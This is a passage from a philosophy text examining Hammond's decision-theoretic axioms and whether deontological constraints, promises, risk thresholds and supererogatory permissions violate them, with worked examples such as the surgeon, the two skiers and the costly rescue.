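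### Does the theorem show that preferences must be complete?

In August 2026, Vasco Grilo posted a summary of Hammond's 1988 paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. The language model Claude had written it, and Grilo reported that Hammond thought it a very good summary of the most important parts. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that the theorem shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as satisfying completeness. He asked whether we should have complete preferences when deciding what to do. He quoted the essay *Winning isn't enough*, which says that such arguments don't imply that people should write down precise probabilities and utilities and calculate the best policy.

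Grilo agreed and posted another answer from Claude. Claude said that completeness comes almost entirely from the assumption that the agent always finds at least one option acceptable. An agent may accept both options because they are equally good or because they are not comparable, so Claude concluded that the theorem can't distinguish the two cases.

This is right about a single pair. If all we know is that the student accepts either medicine or music, we can't tell whether she thinks they are equally good or can't compare them. But we can tell if we add the grant. If she thinks they are equally good, she will always choose medicine with the grant over music, but if she can't compare them, she may still choose music. Hammond's theorem allows the first pattern and rules out the second.

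Hammond's ranking R is complete by construction, but it must also be transitive. A student who can't compare a career in medicine (x) with one in music (y) is willing to choose medicine over music, so x R y. She is also willing to choose music over medicine with a grant (x+), so y R x+. Transitivity would then require x R x+, but she never chooses medicine without the grant when she could have it with the grant. The theorem therefore rules out behaviour that treats options as incomparable, because R must be transitive.

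DiGiovanni's point still holds in a narrower form. Suppose that the student can't compare medicine and music, and decides always to choose music in such cases. She then behaves exactly like someone who prefers music to medicine, with or without a $500 grant, and she can satisfy all of Hammond's conditions. To satisfy them, she has to choose as if she had a complete ranking, even if she settles some choices arbitrarily, so she can't leave a choice open both with and without a small bonus. The theorem doesn't imply that she is wrong about the two careers or that she should think music is better.

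Completeness is also a weaker requirement than it might seem. Gustafsson suggests that to prefer one option to another is to be disposed to rank it higher if you compared them. He compares this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing the sum of every pair. On this view, the student doesn't violate completeness by lacking a ready opinion about most careers, but she does if she compares two careers and still has no ranking of them.

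### Whether independence or the ordering should go

Seidenfeld favored giving up the ordering rather than independence. According to the *Editors' Note* to a discussion of his paper, he argued that giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices, and that Levi's way of giving up the ordering doesn't. McClennen and Hammond wrote the two replies. In his, *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), Hammond opposed giving up either independence or the ordering.

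Katie Steele argues in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice* (2010) that critics have misidentified the crux of the argument, which is more persuasive than they have realized. She thinks the crux is how we model a future choice between branches when the agent is indifferent between them.

Suppose we raise the larger prize in the gamble offered to the woman at the urn to $20 million, and she is now indifferent between the gamble and a certain $1 million. At 9:05, with a white ball in her hand, she might take either. But at 8:55 in the poor tree, where an orange ball pays nothing, planning to take the million gives her an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, while planning to gamble gives her a 10 per cent chance of $20 million, which she much prefers. Replacing the gamble with the million therefore makes the whole tree worse in her eyes at 8:55, even though she will find the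 two equally good if she draws a white ball.

This can't happen to an agent who follows Levi's rule. If two options tie on each of her standards, they still tie after we mix them with the same third lottery, because each standard satisfies expected utility theory. A permissive rule can still lead her into another kind of incoherence, but only with options that don't tie, as happens to the student who can't rank medicine against music and has already passed up the grant.

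Steele thinks Hammond's own argument for the axioms fails. She replaces it with one in the style of a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets that an agent accepts one by one over time and that together guarantee a loss. For philosophers who deny that such a loss matters, she thinks Seidenfeld's argument is the relevant one, because it is supposed to separate theories that relax independence from theories that relax the ordering. She also considers how someone might resist his conclusion.

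One way to avoid the problem is to deny that the woman will be indifferent at 9:05. Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, describes a sophisticated agent whose preferences can adjust to the plan she has adopted. If she planned to gamble, she may prefer the gamble when the time comes, and the tie that caused the problem disappears. Rabinowicz presents this "wise choice" as a way to avoid abandoning plans without having to satisfy independence. It requires giving up separability, Hammond's consistency in subtrees, which would prevent her preferences from adjusting to the plan. It also requires giving up reduction to normal form, which would make her treat the tree as a single choice from a list of plans, including plans she can predict she won't carry out.

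The student can use the same defence. If she waits on Friday because she plans to study music, and her plan makes her prefer music on Monday, she won't end up with medicine and no grant. Her preferences on Monday would then depend on her plan as well as on the two offers in front of her, just as the woman's would. Anyone who allows this for the woman can't use the lost $500 as a reason to complete the student's ranking.

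## Whether moral constraints and promises break the axiom

The student who couldn't rank medicine against music was choosing her own career. People who keep promises or refuse to kill act for different reasons, but they can break the same conditions. To see which condition each breaks, we can keep the consequence domain narrow, so that end points record only who lives, who dies and who gets what. Hammond would answer several of these cases by widening the domain, but we first need to know what the narrow one leaves out.

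### Killing one to save five

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and a healthy patient whose organs could save them. Suppose she refuses to kill the healthy patient, so the five die. Now suppose instead that the same six people are all ill, and she has a supply of a drug that one of them needs in full and the other five need a fifth of each. She treats the five, and the one dies.

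Each tree has one choice node and two end points, and the feasible set is the same in both. Either five people live and one dies, or one lives and five die. The surgeon chooses the second outcome in the organ case and the first in the drug case, so she breaks the consequentialist axiom. She can't break consistency in subtrees, since neither tree has a second choice node.

The surgeon's disagreement with Hammond is more basic than that of the sophisticated woman at the urn, who chose differently in trees with different shapes. The surgeon's two trees have the same shape. Without the labels "operate" and "treat" on their branches, they are identical, so a behaviour norm must prescribe the same behaviour in both. Hammond thinks it is obvious that identical trees represent the same problem. The surgeon can agree, but she denies that a tree with only these consequences fully describes either of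 her problems, because it omits what she would have to do to the person who dies.

Philosophers who defend constraints like the surgeon's are called deontologists. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* explains constraints as agent-relative, meaning that they give each person a different aim. The surgeon's aim is that she doesn't kill, and yours is that you don't, so she may not kill one person even to stop you from killing two. McNaughton and Rawling, in *On Defending Deontology*, adopt the philosopher W. D. Ross's more traditional defence, that the right is independent of the good. If so, one of two acts with equally good results can be right and the other wrong, and the surgeon's choices need no further explanation.

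Others want a further explanation. If killing is so bad, it seems strange to forbid a killing that would reduce the number of killings. This is the paradox of deontology, which Bruns (2021) tries to resolve. One answer is that constraints reflect people's moral status. If nobody may cut up the healthy patient even to save five others, then everyone, including the five who die, is more inviolable than they would otherwise be. McNaughton and Rawling reject defences that rest on the value of having constraints. A critic could also reply that the five would have a higher status of another kind if morality required the surgeon to do whatever would save them.

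Constraints can also make an agent choose differently before and after she learns who will be affected. In an example from Kowalczyk (2022), three people are trapped in three suitcases, and nobody knows who is in which. A runaway trolley is about to hit two of the suitcases, and you can stop it by toppling the third onto the track from a footbridge. If you do nothing, each person has a 2/3 chance of dying. Toppling the suitcase lowers this to 1/3. Someone who would never push a person off a bridge might still topple the suitcase, since it improves everyone's chances.

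Now suppose you open the suitcases first and would then refuse to topple the one on the bridge, whoever was in it. If you had to pick a complete plan before opening them, you would presumably choose "topple it, whoever is inside", since that plan gives all three people the same chance and kills the fewest. The tree and the list of plans have the same feasible set, but you choose differently from them. You also treat each later node as a new problem, so the axiom that fails is again the consequentialist one.

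### A ticket promised to Sam

Suppose a woman has a spare ticket for Saturday's match, and it would be fine to give it to either of her neighbours, Sam and Tess. On Monday she can promise it to Sam, promise it to Tess, or say nothing. If she promises it to Sam, she must give it to him on Saturday.

An agent has promised Sam a ticket, and n is her choice node on Saturday. In the whole tree T, β(T, n) contains only the branch on which Sam gets the ticket. But the subtree T(n), taken as a new problem, contains no promise, so β(T(n), n) contains both branches. Because the two sets differ, her behaviour violates consistency in subtrees.

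In this tree she satisfies the consequentialist axiom. She might promise the ticket to either neighbour, so either could acceptably end up with it, just as if she were choosing from a list. But a promise-keeper, too, breaks the axiom in some trees. Suppose the club cancels any ticket that nobody has claimed by Monday night, and she can only reach Sam. If she promises it to him, she could still hand it to Tess on Saturday, so the feasible set contains outcomes where Sam gets it, where Tess gets it and where it goes to waste. From a list, she would accept either of the first two. In the tree, she accepts only the one where Sam gets it, because she could give it to Tess only by breaking her word.

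Like McClennen's resolute woman, the promise-keeper lets the past affect her choice, but her reason for doing so still applies when she has to act. Sam still has a claim to the ticket on Saturday and could reasonably complain if he didn't get it. Ross thought such a claim doesn't depend on the benefits of honouring it. He thought we should keep a promise to one person that would produce 1,000 units of good, even if breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else.

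This doesn't show that only the past matters. If Tess needed to be at the match to meet a doctor who could save her life, most people would say the woman should break her promise. But she would still violate consistency in subtrees whenever the stakes were lower, because the condition rules out giving a past promise any weight unless we record it at the end points.

Since the subtree doesn't include the promise, the agent can also know everything in the subtree and still be uncertain about what she ought to do. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney imagines having a ticket to a big game and vaguely remembering a promise to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. He has the same two options whether or not he made the promise. In another version, he definitely replied to her message, but he was on strong painkillers and isn't sure whether such a promise counts. A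 rule about promises therefore has to cover cases where there is only some chance of breaking one.

### Safety first, whatever the cost

Vallentyne describes a mixed theory, constrained act consequentialism, which first eliminates every act that violates a constraint and then requires the agent to choose one of the remaining acts with good enough consequences. It forbids killing one innocent person to save ten from a terrorist, even if the result would be better. In the narrow domain, an agent who follows a constraint on killing violates the axiom in the same way as the surgeon. But some absolute constraints concern only who dies and who gets what, and these fit the domain.

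Suppose an engineer will never accept a higher risk of someone dying to save money, so she ranks bridge designs by the chance that they will kill somebody and considers price only if two designs are equally safe. This is a lexicographic ranking, like the cautious patient's, so she meets all three of Hammond's axioms and breaks only continuity.

If the end points also recorded whether the agent had killed anyone, a surgeon could use the same kind of ranking. She would choose the option with the lowest chance of her killing anyone and use the number of survivors only to break ties. So an absolute constraint conflicts with the consequentialist axiom when it depends on something that the consequence domain leaves out, not simply because it is absolute.

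The engineer's ranking differs from Vallentyne's filter when there is risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost any act has some chance of being a forbidden kind of act. For example, whatever you do this afternoon might break a promise you have forgotten. If the filter eliminates every act with any chance of violating a constraint, it may leave no acts in some trees, and unrestricted domain then fails. The engineer's ranking avoids this because one of her options always has the lowest risk.

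It also matters how we represent absolute priority. Tarsney uses a model by Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, in which violating an absolute prohibition has a value of minus infinity. Minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity, so an agent who maximized expected value would consider a 1 per cent risk of killing as bad as certain killing. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a bridge has already collapsed and killed someone through the engineer's fault. If it hasn't, she must choose between a safe repair and a deadly one, and she chooses the safe one. But if she has to choose a plan before finding out whether the bridge has collapsed, both plans have an expected value of minus infinity, and she would accept either. She breaks independence and therefore one of Hammond's three axioms. With the lexicographic ranking, she would choose the plan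 with the safe repair, since it has a 50 per cent chance of a death instead of 100 per cent.

Defenders of absolute constraints see the loss of continuity as a merit. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they didn't commit, and anyone who agrees will reject a theory that sets a point at which it becomes acceptable, as continuity requires. Hammond's arguments for the other conditions concern whether choices in different trees are consistent with each other, and the engineer's choices are.

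However, she will hardly ever consider anything except risk, because two designs almost never have exactly the same chance of killing someone. She would spend any amount of money to reduce that chance by one in a billion. Huemer makes a similar point about Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods can make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Almost anyone has a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if we pay them to try. If masterpieces had absolute priority, we would have to give all our charitable donations to art and none to people living in poverty.

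### A 5 per cent limit

To avoid this, many deontologists tolerate small risks. Huemer lists three possibilities for an absolute rule. It can forbid any risk of a violation, forbid only acts that are certain to violate it, or forbid acts whose risk of violating it exceeds some threshold. A rule of the second kind would almost never apply, because we are almost never certain. So the threshold seems the sensible choice.

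Suppose an agent won't do anything that has more than a 5 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raised a problem for rules of this kind, and Tarsney illustrates it with their example of two skiers. Each skier is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the agent can prevent it only by shooting the skier. She ought to shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose, but she must not shoot one who is unaware of the danger, because he is innocent. Suppose each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other.

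| | Chance of killing an innocent skier | People saved |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot neither | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot one | 4% | 10 |
| Shoot both | 7.84% | 20 |

The chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84 per cent. If the agent makes one decision about both skiers, shooting both would exceed the risk limit, so she shoots only one. If she decides about one skier and then the other, each shot carries a 4 per cent risk, so she shoots both. The feasible set is the same in both trees but she chooses differently, so she breaks the consequentialist axiom.

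She could avoid this by keeping a running total. After shooting one skier, she would have used up 4 of her 5 per cent and would have to spare the other. But an agent who had just arrived and faced the same choice about the remaining skier would shoot him. So an agent who keeps a running total breaks consistency in subtrees. Tarsney notes that a running total would also give each person a lifetime budget for moral risk, so one person could be allowed to take a risk that another was not, only because the other had taken more risks in the past.

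One of the two conditions has to fail, because a ranking with a threshold violates independence. Suppose the agent prefers a 4 per cent risk that saves ten people to no risk and nobody saved. Mixing each option half and half with a third option that has a 10 per cent risk gives risks of 7 per cent and 5 per cent. Only the second mixture is within the limit, so she now prefers it.

Huemer's own example is criminal punishment. If a court may convict someone when there is a small enough chance that they are innocent, it may convict each of thousands of such defendants. But then it is virtually certain to punish some innocent people. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent, it seems wrong to set up such a court.

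The problem also arises when the absolute priority is to achieve something. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away, and two struggling artists need $10,000 each. You think that a good enough chance of a masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief, but each artist's chance is slightly too low. If you consider each gift separately, you should give the money to the poor instead. But the chance that at least one of the two artists produces a masterpiece is above the threshold, so you should support both.

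Tarsney defends thresholds. One common complaint is that any particular number is arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise should be fine and a 28 per cent chance forbidden. He replies that we can derive a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In the case of the painting, he ranks breaking a promise below everything else and keeping one above everything else. If there was no promise, he gives an afternoon of painting a value of 5 and an afternoon at the game a value of 20. If there is a 50 per cent chance that he made the promise, his chances of reaching each level are:

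| | Broken promise or better | 5 or better | 20 or better | Kept promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go to the game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, so he ought to paint. If the chance of a promise is only 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of a value of at least 20 and painting has a 49 per cent chance, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore 50 per cent. It falls to 40 per cent if he thinks there is also a one in three chance that his team will lose and he will have a miserable time.

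This explains why a threshold might exist, but a limit of 50 per cent is much too high for killing. Tarsney admits that it would be implausible to tell a judge not to worry about a 49 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person. He says that deontologists could add stricter principles, such as a limit of 5 per cent, but would have to justify them separately.

His answer to the problem of the two skiers is to judge each choice separately, not in combination. The agent may therefore shoot both skiers. She may even do so with a single bullet, as long as she could have shot them one at a time, because she is still making two choices. But if any shot would hit both, she faces a single choice with a 7.84 per cent risk and must not shoot.

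So if her only options are to shoot both skiers or neither, she shoots neither, but if she can also shoot either one alone, she shoots both. No ordering gives this result, because if shooting both is best out of all four options, it must be at least as good as shooting neither. Tarsney accepts that this is very counterintuitive, but he argues that anyone who believes in absolute constraints has to accept something similar. He starts with an agent who runs a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If this is permissible, it seems permissible to do it 1,000 times, with different people at risk each time, and also to do it all at once by pressing 1,000 buttons or a master button that triggers them all. The chance of killing at least one innocent person is then about 99.996 per cent, and on average ten will die.

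Another small change leads to killing ten particular people for certain to save 10,000, which the absolutist forbids. Tarsney thinks the least implausible step for the absolutist to reject is the one that removes the 1,000 separate buttons and leaves only the master button. Removing them doesn't change the probability of any death, but it replaces 1,000 choices with one. Under Hammond's axioms, this difference can't matter, because the agent would have pressed the master button anyway, and taking away options she rejected can't make pressing it wrong.

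### Not now

We might make room for constraints by including in the consequences whether the agent did the killing. The surgeon could then choose the outcome in which she kills the fewest people. But many deontologists think she shouldn't kill one person even to prevent herself from killing two others later, and this rule is harder to build into the consequences.

Suppose a woman works for a gang and has never managed to back out of a job. On Sunday, her boss makes her choose between a job on Monday, in which she will kill one person, and a job on Tuesday, in which she will kill two. Her rule is not to kill now, and taking either job on Sunday doesn't break it. She takes Monday's job because it means fewer killings.

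In another tree, her boss has already given her the job of killing two people on Tuesday. On Monday, he offers to release her from it if she kills one person immediately. Her rule forbids this, so she refuses, and on Tuesday she kills the two people.

Suppose the end points record who was killed, who killed them and when. In both trees, either she kills one person on Monday or she kills two on Tuesday. She chooses the Monday killing in the first tree and the Tuesday killings in the second, so she breaks the consequentialist axiom even with this wider domain. Including the dates doesn't prevent this, because her rule is about killing now, and "now" is Sunday at one node and Monday at another. An end point comes after all the choices and describes what happened in the same way whichever node she chose from.

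Someone who wanted to minimize her own killings, whenever they occurred, would accept the boss's offer on Monday and could satisfy all of Hammond's conditions with end points that record who did the killing. So it isn't enough to say that constraints are agent-relative. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, argues that deontologists have underestimated this problem. Agent-relativity explains why I shouldn't kill one person to stop someone else from killing five, but not why I shouldn't kill one to stop myself from killing five. Johnson rejects the view that I may violate a constraint to minimize my own violations, and proposes that constraints are relative to times as well as to agents.

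Tarsney takes a similar view. He thinks I ought not to lie now even if lying is the only way to get out of a situation in which I would certainly tell five equally bad lies. He regards this refusal to trade one violation against others as a central feature of deontology. In the gang example, we could defend the refusal by pointing out that Monday's victim has a claim against being killed, which the woman's expected behaviour on Tuesday doesn't weaken.

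*A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* (2021) defends the opposite view, that we have a duty to violate fewer rights when this is the only way to avoid violating more equally important ones later. The paper argues that this duty follows from widely accepted consistency requirements on choice. As the two trees show, Hammond's axiom leads to the same conclusion if the woman would choose Monday's job on Sunday. Someone who is sure that she should refuse on Monday can treat this as a reason to reject the requirements. The woman could also refuse to pick a job on Sunday, but the boss will then pick one for her, and it might be Tuesday's.

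The example works only if the woman cannot refuse on Tuesday. If Tuesday were a choice node where she followed her rule, she would refuse then as well and kill nobody. Johnson's problem arises only for people who expect to do wrong whatever they decide now, like the man who knows he will keep taking the drug.

### A costly rescue and a lunch

The philosopher Frances Kamm described a case in which moral permissions can't form an ordering at all. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, presents a version of it. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you pass a collapsing building with someone trapped inside. You can save them, but it will crush both your arms. You can also go to the café, or you can do nothing, which costs you no more than going to the café. If we consider these options in pairs:

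- Doing nothing against the rescue: you may do either, because nobody has to give up both arms to save a stranger.
- The rescue against the promise: you may do either, because saving a life is a good enough reason to miss lunch, but you don't have to lose your arms for it.
- The promise against doing nothing: you must keep your promise.

In Hammond's notation, x R y means that you may choose x when the only alternative is y. Here, doing nothing R carrying out the rescue, and carrying out the rescue R keeping the promise. Transitivity would require doing nothing R keeping the promise, but you may not break your promise in order to do nothing.

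This case has the same structure as that of the student who couldn't rank two careers. Keeping the promise is like medicine with the grant, doing nothing is like medicine without it, and the rescue is like music. When all three options are available, you may keep your promise or carry out the rescue, but you may not do nothing. Suppose you must first choose between going to the café and going to the building, where you can then attempt the rescue or do nothing. If you treat this later choice as a new problem, you may do nothing, even though you should have rejected that option when all three were available. If you avoid this by never going to the building, you can no longer acceptably carry out the rescue. Either way, you break the consequentialist axiom.

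Hammond's proof of transitivity rules out this pattern at the step where he infers that if x is acceptable out of three options and y R x, then y is acceptable too. In the example, x is the rescue and y is doing nothing. The step relies on the assumption that if you may go to the building to rescue someone, you may then do whatever would be acceptable for someone who was already there. A natural reply is that if you missed lunch to save a life, you must save it, or you no longer have an excuse for breaking your promise. This reply satisfies the consequentialist axiom in this tree but breaks consistency in subtrees, since someone in the same place who had made no promise would be allowed to do nothing.

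Muñoz thinks the intransitivity is harmless, because what we may do depends on our prerogatives as well as our reasons to do good. A prerogative permits an act without counting in its favour. An option is obligatory if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative. Suppose the reasons for doing nothing have a weight of 1, those for keeping the promise 3 and those for the rescue 5, and your prerogative to keep your arms has a weight of 10. In a choice between the rescue and doing nothing, 5 doesn't outweigh 1 + 10, so you don't have to carry out the rescue. In a choice between keeping the promise and doing nothing, your arms are safe either way, so the prerogative doesn't apply. You have to keep the promise, because 3 outweighs 1.

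The same prerogative therefore counts in one pair of options but not in the other. Muñoz calls it comparative, because it depends on how much an option would harm you compared with the alternative. He objects to explanations by Kamm and by Archer (2016, *Moral Obligation, Self-Interest and The Transitivity Problem*) that treat the rescue itself as strongly justified. If saving one person were that strongly justified, it would still be permissible when you could save two at the same cost to yourself. But it seems clearly wrong to lose both arms saving one person and pointlessly leave the other to die.

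That example, from the philosopher Joe Horton, produces the same pattern without a promise. If you can either do nothing or save one person, you may do either. The same is true if you can either do nothing or save two. But you may not save only one when you could save two for the same sacrifice. So we can't avoid the problem by counting the promise among the consequences. It arises whenever morality permits someone to avoid a large sacrifice but doesn't permit them to make that sacrifice and do less good than they could.

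Muñoz's theory is also fairly orderly. An option is permissible on a list exactly when it is permissible against each alternative taken one at a time, so a permissible option stays permissible when others are removed. The theory fails only Hammond's stronger requirement that if two options are both permissible as a pair, adding a third must leave both permissible or make both impermissible. It is easy to see why someone might reject this requirement. If you can do nothing or save a life, and we add the option of keeping a promise, you lose your excuse for doing nothing but not your excuse for saving a life.

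| Agent | Condition broken | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Won't kill one to save five, but saves five rather than one | Consequentialist axiom | She chooses differently between the same two outcomes |
| Keeps promises | Consistency in subtrees, and in some trees the consequentialist axiom | A promise made before the node limits what she may do there |
| Puts safety before any amount of money | Continuity only | Her ranking satisfies independence, but no sum of money makes up for a risk |
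| Won't exceed a 5 per cent risk of killing an innocent person | Consequentialist axiom if she judges each act alone, consistency in subtrees if she keeps a running total | Two acts with a 4 per cent risk have a combined risk of 7.84 per cent |
| Won't kill one now to avoid killing two later | Consequentialist axiom, even if end points record who killed whom and when | "Now" refers to a different time at each node |
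| May refuse a costly rescue, but not break a promise to do nothing | Consequentialist axiom if she treats later choices as new, consistency in subtrees if missing lunch commits her to the rescue | Her permissions are not transitive |

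## Whether moral considerations can be written into the consequences

Most of these agents break an axiom because they care about something that the end points leave out. Hammond, replying to two critics of consequentialism in ethics, Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams, answered that the consequences should include it. If it matters that the surgeon has killed someone, then "the surgeon killed him" belongs in the consequence domain, and the organ case and the drug case no longer offer the same lotteries.

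### The gap that Hammond denies

Williams saw that one could keep adding to an act's consequences until they covered everything relevant to its merits. Consequentialism would then be safe from counterexamples, but only because it no longer ruled anything out. Sen thought some additions were essential, since earlier theories had paid too little attention to rights and to who does what. But he took consequentialism to require judging actions entirely by how good their consequences are, and he thought that even after everything had been added, this requirement could still differ from a deontology that takes consequences seriously.

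The surgeon can illustrate such a gap. Suppose the end points include the fact that she killed the healthy patient. She thinks that this would be a terrible thing to have happened, but that five deaths would be worse, so the outcome in which she kills him is better overall. She still thinks that she must not kill him, even though the end points leave nothing out.

Hammond claims that whatever a deontologist's assessment relies on can go into the domain of consequences. He accepts Williams's point that this makes consequentialism a tautology, but adds that it becomes a substantive claim once we specify the domain. He would rather philosophers argued about which consequences are ethically relevant than about a doctrine that anyone can make true by definition. If they object to the word "consequence", he is willing to consider "assessment", although this would depart from the usual language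 of decision theory.

Whether Hammond has closed the gap depends on what the ranking represents. His relation R records what an agent may choose, so if the surgeon may not kill the patient, R ranks refusing above killing. We derive R from her view of what is right, so the two can't conflict. Sen was talking about goodness, which can conflict with that view. Hammond can therefore show that the surgeon satisfies his axiom, which is all his theorem needs, and Sen can still say that she isn't a moral consequentialist.

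### Turning a constraint into a ranking

Moral philosophers call a similar strategy consequentializing. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take the features of an act that a moral theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. Jennie Louise and Douglas Portmore later defended versions of this idea.

Suppose a woman can stop a man from killing two people only by killing one person herself, and she accepts Nozick's side-constraint against killing. We can rewrite the constraint in four steps.

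1. We record the killings in the outcomes. If she acts, she has killed one person and he has killed nobody. If she refuses, she has killed nobody and he has killed two.
2. We count killings as bad. If they all count equally, acting is better, because it leads to one killing instead of two. This is the opposite of what the constraint requires.
3. We let the ranking depend on who is choosing. Relative to her, an outcome is worse the more people she has killed, and other people's killings only break ties. Refusing is now best relative to her. Relative to the man, the outcome in which she acts is best, because he has killed nobody.
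4. We set the weights. The ranking in step 3 gives her an absolute constraint against killing to prevent other people's killings. If one killing of her own instead counted as much as ten by others, she would kill one person to prevent eleven killings but not to prevent nine.

The new theory gives the same verdicts as the constraint in cases of this kind, but critics doubt that it should be called consequentialist. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, reserves "consequentialism" for theories that give every agent the same aim, because consequentialism began as a generalization of utilitarianism and this usage draws a sharper contrast with its rivals. Mark Schroeder (2007) questioned whether we understand "good relative to her" at all. It doesn't mean "good for her", since refusing may be a disaster for her, and it doesn't mean "good". Much of consequentialism's appeal comes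 from the thought that it can't be wrong to make things go as well as possible, and that may not hold once "well" means something different for each person.

Brown lets the consequentializer use "the good" as a technical term for whatever we ought to maximize, as chemists once used "phlogiston" for whatever burning bodies release. Even so, he argues, some theories can't be made consequentialist. He counts a theory as consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds always puts the right options at the top. The woman's constraint fails this test because she and the man should choose differently between the same two worlds. We could rank pairs of a world and a person instead, but then far too many rankings would fit, because nobody ever chooses between "the first world, for her" and "the second world, for him", and we can place these pairs in either order without changing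 anyone's duties. Without calling views like the woman's incoherent, Brown says that they are incompatible with there being a single good that we all ought to maximize, and that we should understand them as giving each person something different to maximize.

This doesn't undermine Hammond's theorem, which concerns one rule of behaviour at a time and needs only one ranking for each. Two other kinds of theory that Brown says we can't consequentialize are a problem for Hammond as well. One kind forbids violating any right, even when every option available to an agent violates one. It then permits none of her options, whereas Hammond requires a norm to permit at least one at every decision node.

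The other is a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the wellbeing that the best option would. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the 100 is right and the 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the cut-off falls to 80 and both are right. No single ranking can put 100 above 80 in the first case and rank them equally in the second. A defender of the theory could reply that "80 when the best available was 120" is a different consequence from "80 when the best available was 100". This would remove the conflict, so we need to know how much a consequence may include.

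### When every path is its own consequence

Hammond set no limit on what can count as a consequence. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, quotes a passage from Hammond's 1988 paper saying that if regrets, sunk costs or "even the structure of the tree itself" matter to how we should behave, they are already in the consequence domain. Hammond left to "practical normative theory" the question of whether they matter, even though the axiom's main claim is that the structure of the tree doesn't.

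Suppose each end point records the whole path that led to it. The patient who signs a form before her scan can then end up with "relief, after signing for tablets", and the patient who decides after the scan can end up with "relief, after choosing tablets when the scan was bad". The two trees used to have the same feasible set, and now they have no lottery in common. The lotteries in any tree's feasible set together include every path through the tree, so we can reconstruct the tree from them. Two different trees therefore can't have the same feasible set, and an axiom about trees with the same feasible set rules out nothing.

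Hammond's theory now allows the patient to sign for the operation in one tree and insist on tablets after the scan in the other. It even allows the choices of the man who is curious about the drug, though it grew out of cases like his. His choices are no longer inconsistent because "one dose, by arrangement" and "one dose, by stopping" are now different consequences.

Consistency in subtrees still constrains choice. At 9:05 the woman at the urn has drawn a white ball in both the rich tree and the poor one, so the paths behind her are the same and she must make the same choice in both. But she can take the million both times and still pick the 10 per cent chance of $5 million from a list, so she can have Allais's preferences and satisfy every condition. If we also want to let her choose differently in the two trees, the end points have to record what an orange ball would have paid, which isn't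 on her path.

Hammond can't rely on the tautology and the theorem at the same time. If he can enlarge the domain of consequences whenever someone produces a counterexample, no behaviour counts against the axiom, and it implies nothing about the agent's ranking. If he fixes the domain first, the theorem is substantive, but so is the objection that he has left something out of the domain.

### A broken promise where nobody promised

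A natural compromise is to record only what matters ethically. For example, we could record whether the woman with the spare ticket broke her promise to Sam, but not what day it was or who spoke first. Pettit gives some support to this, since he thinks the consequences of a choice include effects that the agent doesn't cause in the ordinary sense, such as breaking a promise she made earlier. But this makes trouble for Hammond's proof, because a tree can't truthfully end in a broken promise unless the agent has made a promise.

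Suppose there is an even chance that Sam will phone on Monday. If he does, the woman will promise him the ticket, and on Saturday she can either break her promise and give it to Tess (p) or give it to Sam (q). If he doesn't phone, her cousin gets it (r). Her feasible set is

{½p + ½r, ½q + ½r}.

The proof of independence starts by treating Saturday's choice as a new problem. This step still works, because we can draw a tree that starts on Saturday, after she has made the promise, and whose end points correctly describe what happens. Mixing her choice with r also works. But the proof then compares this tree with a flat one, in which she chooses between the two mixtures once, before she knows whether Sam will phone. In the flat tree, she has nothing left to decide on Saturday, so she can't break her promise then. She could arrange on Sunday for Tess to get the ticket and still promise it to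 Sam when he phones, but that promise would be insincere, which is different from a sincere promise that she later breaks. No accurate flat tree has the required end points, so the proof fails when it replaces one tree with the other.

We could still define her ranking of the two mixtures by what she does in the tree where chance moves first. Independence would then hold automatically, because the ranking would just be another description of her choice on Saturday. But independence was meant to be a claim about a different choice, the one she makes in advance.

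Hammond could insist that the flat tree belongs in the domain even though it could never occur, since he wants his theory to cover hypothetical problems too. Brown makes a similar assumption when he lets any agent choose from any set of worlds, including worlds in which the agent never exists. He thinks it isn't completely incomprehensible to ask whether it would be wrong to choose never to have existed. But he admits that if we considered only realistic choices, there might be no world that two different people could both choose, in which case his argument against agent-relative theories would lose its force.

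We can ask whether a broken promise is worse than a lost ticket without imagining a decision tree that offers both. But then we are ranking outcomes directly, whereas Hammond wanted to derive the ranking from behaviour, because many people doubt that ethics has to start with a ranking. If we decide what someone would choose in the impossible trees by asking which outcome is better, we assume much of what he set out to prove.

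Some impossible trees are also hard to make sense of. John Broome pointed out that Savage's theory needs what he calls the rectangular field assumption, that the agent's ranking includes every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Beckmann says Hammond's theory needs this too, and applies it to the mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. She would have to rank a prospect in which her son gets the treat fairly if the coin lands heads and unfairly if it lands tails. To picture this, she would have to imagine that she both did and didn't let the coin decide.

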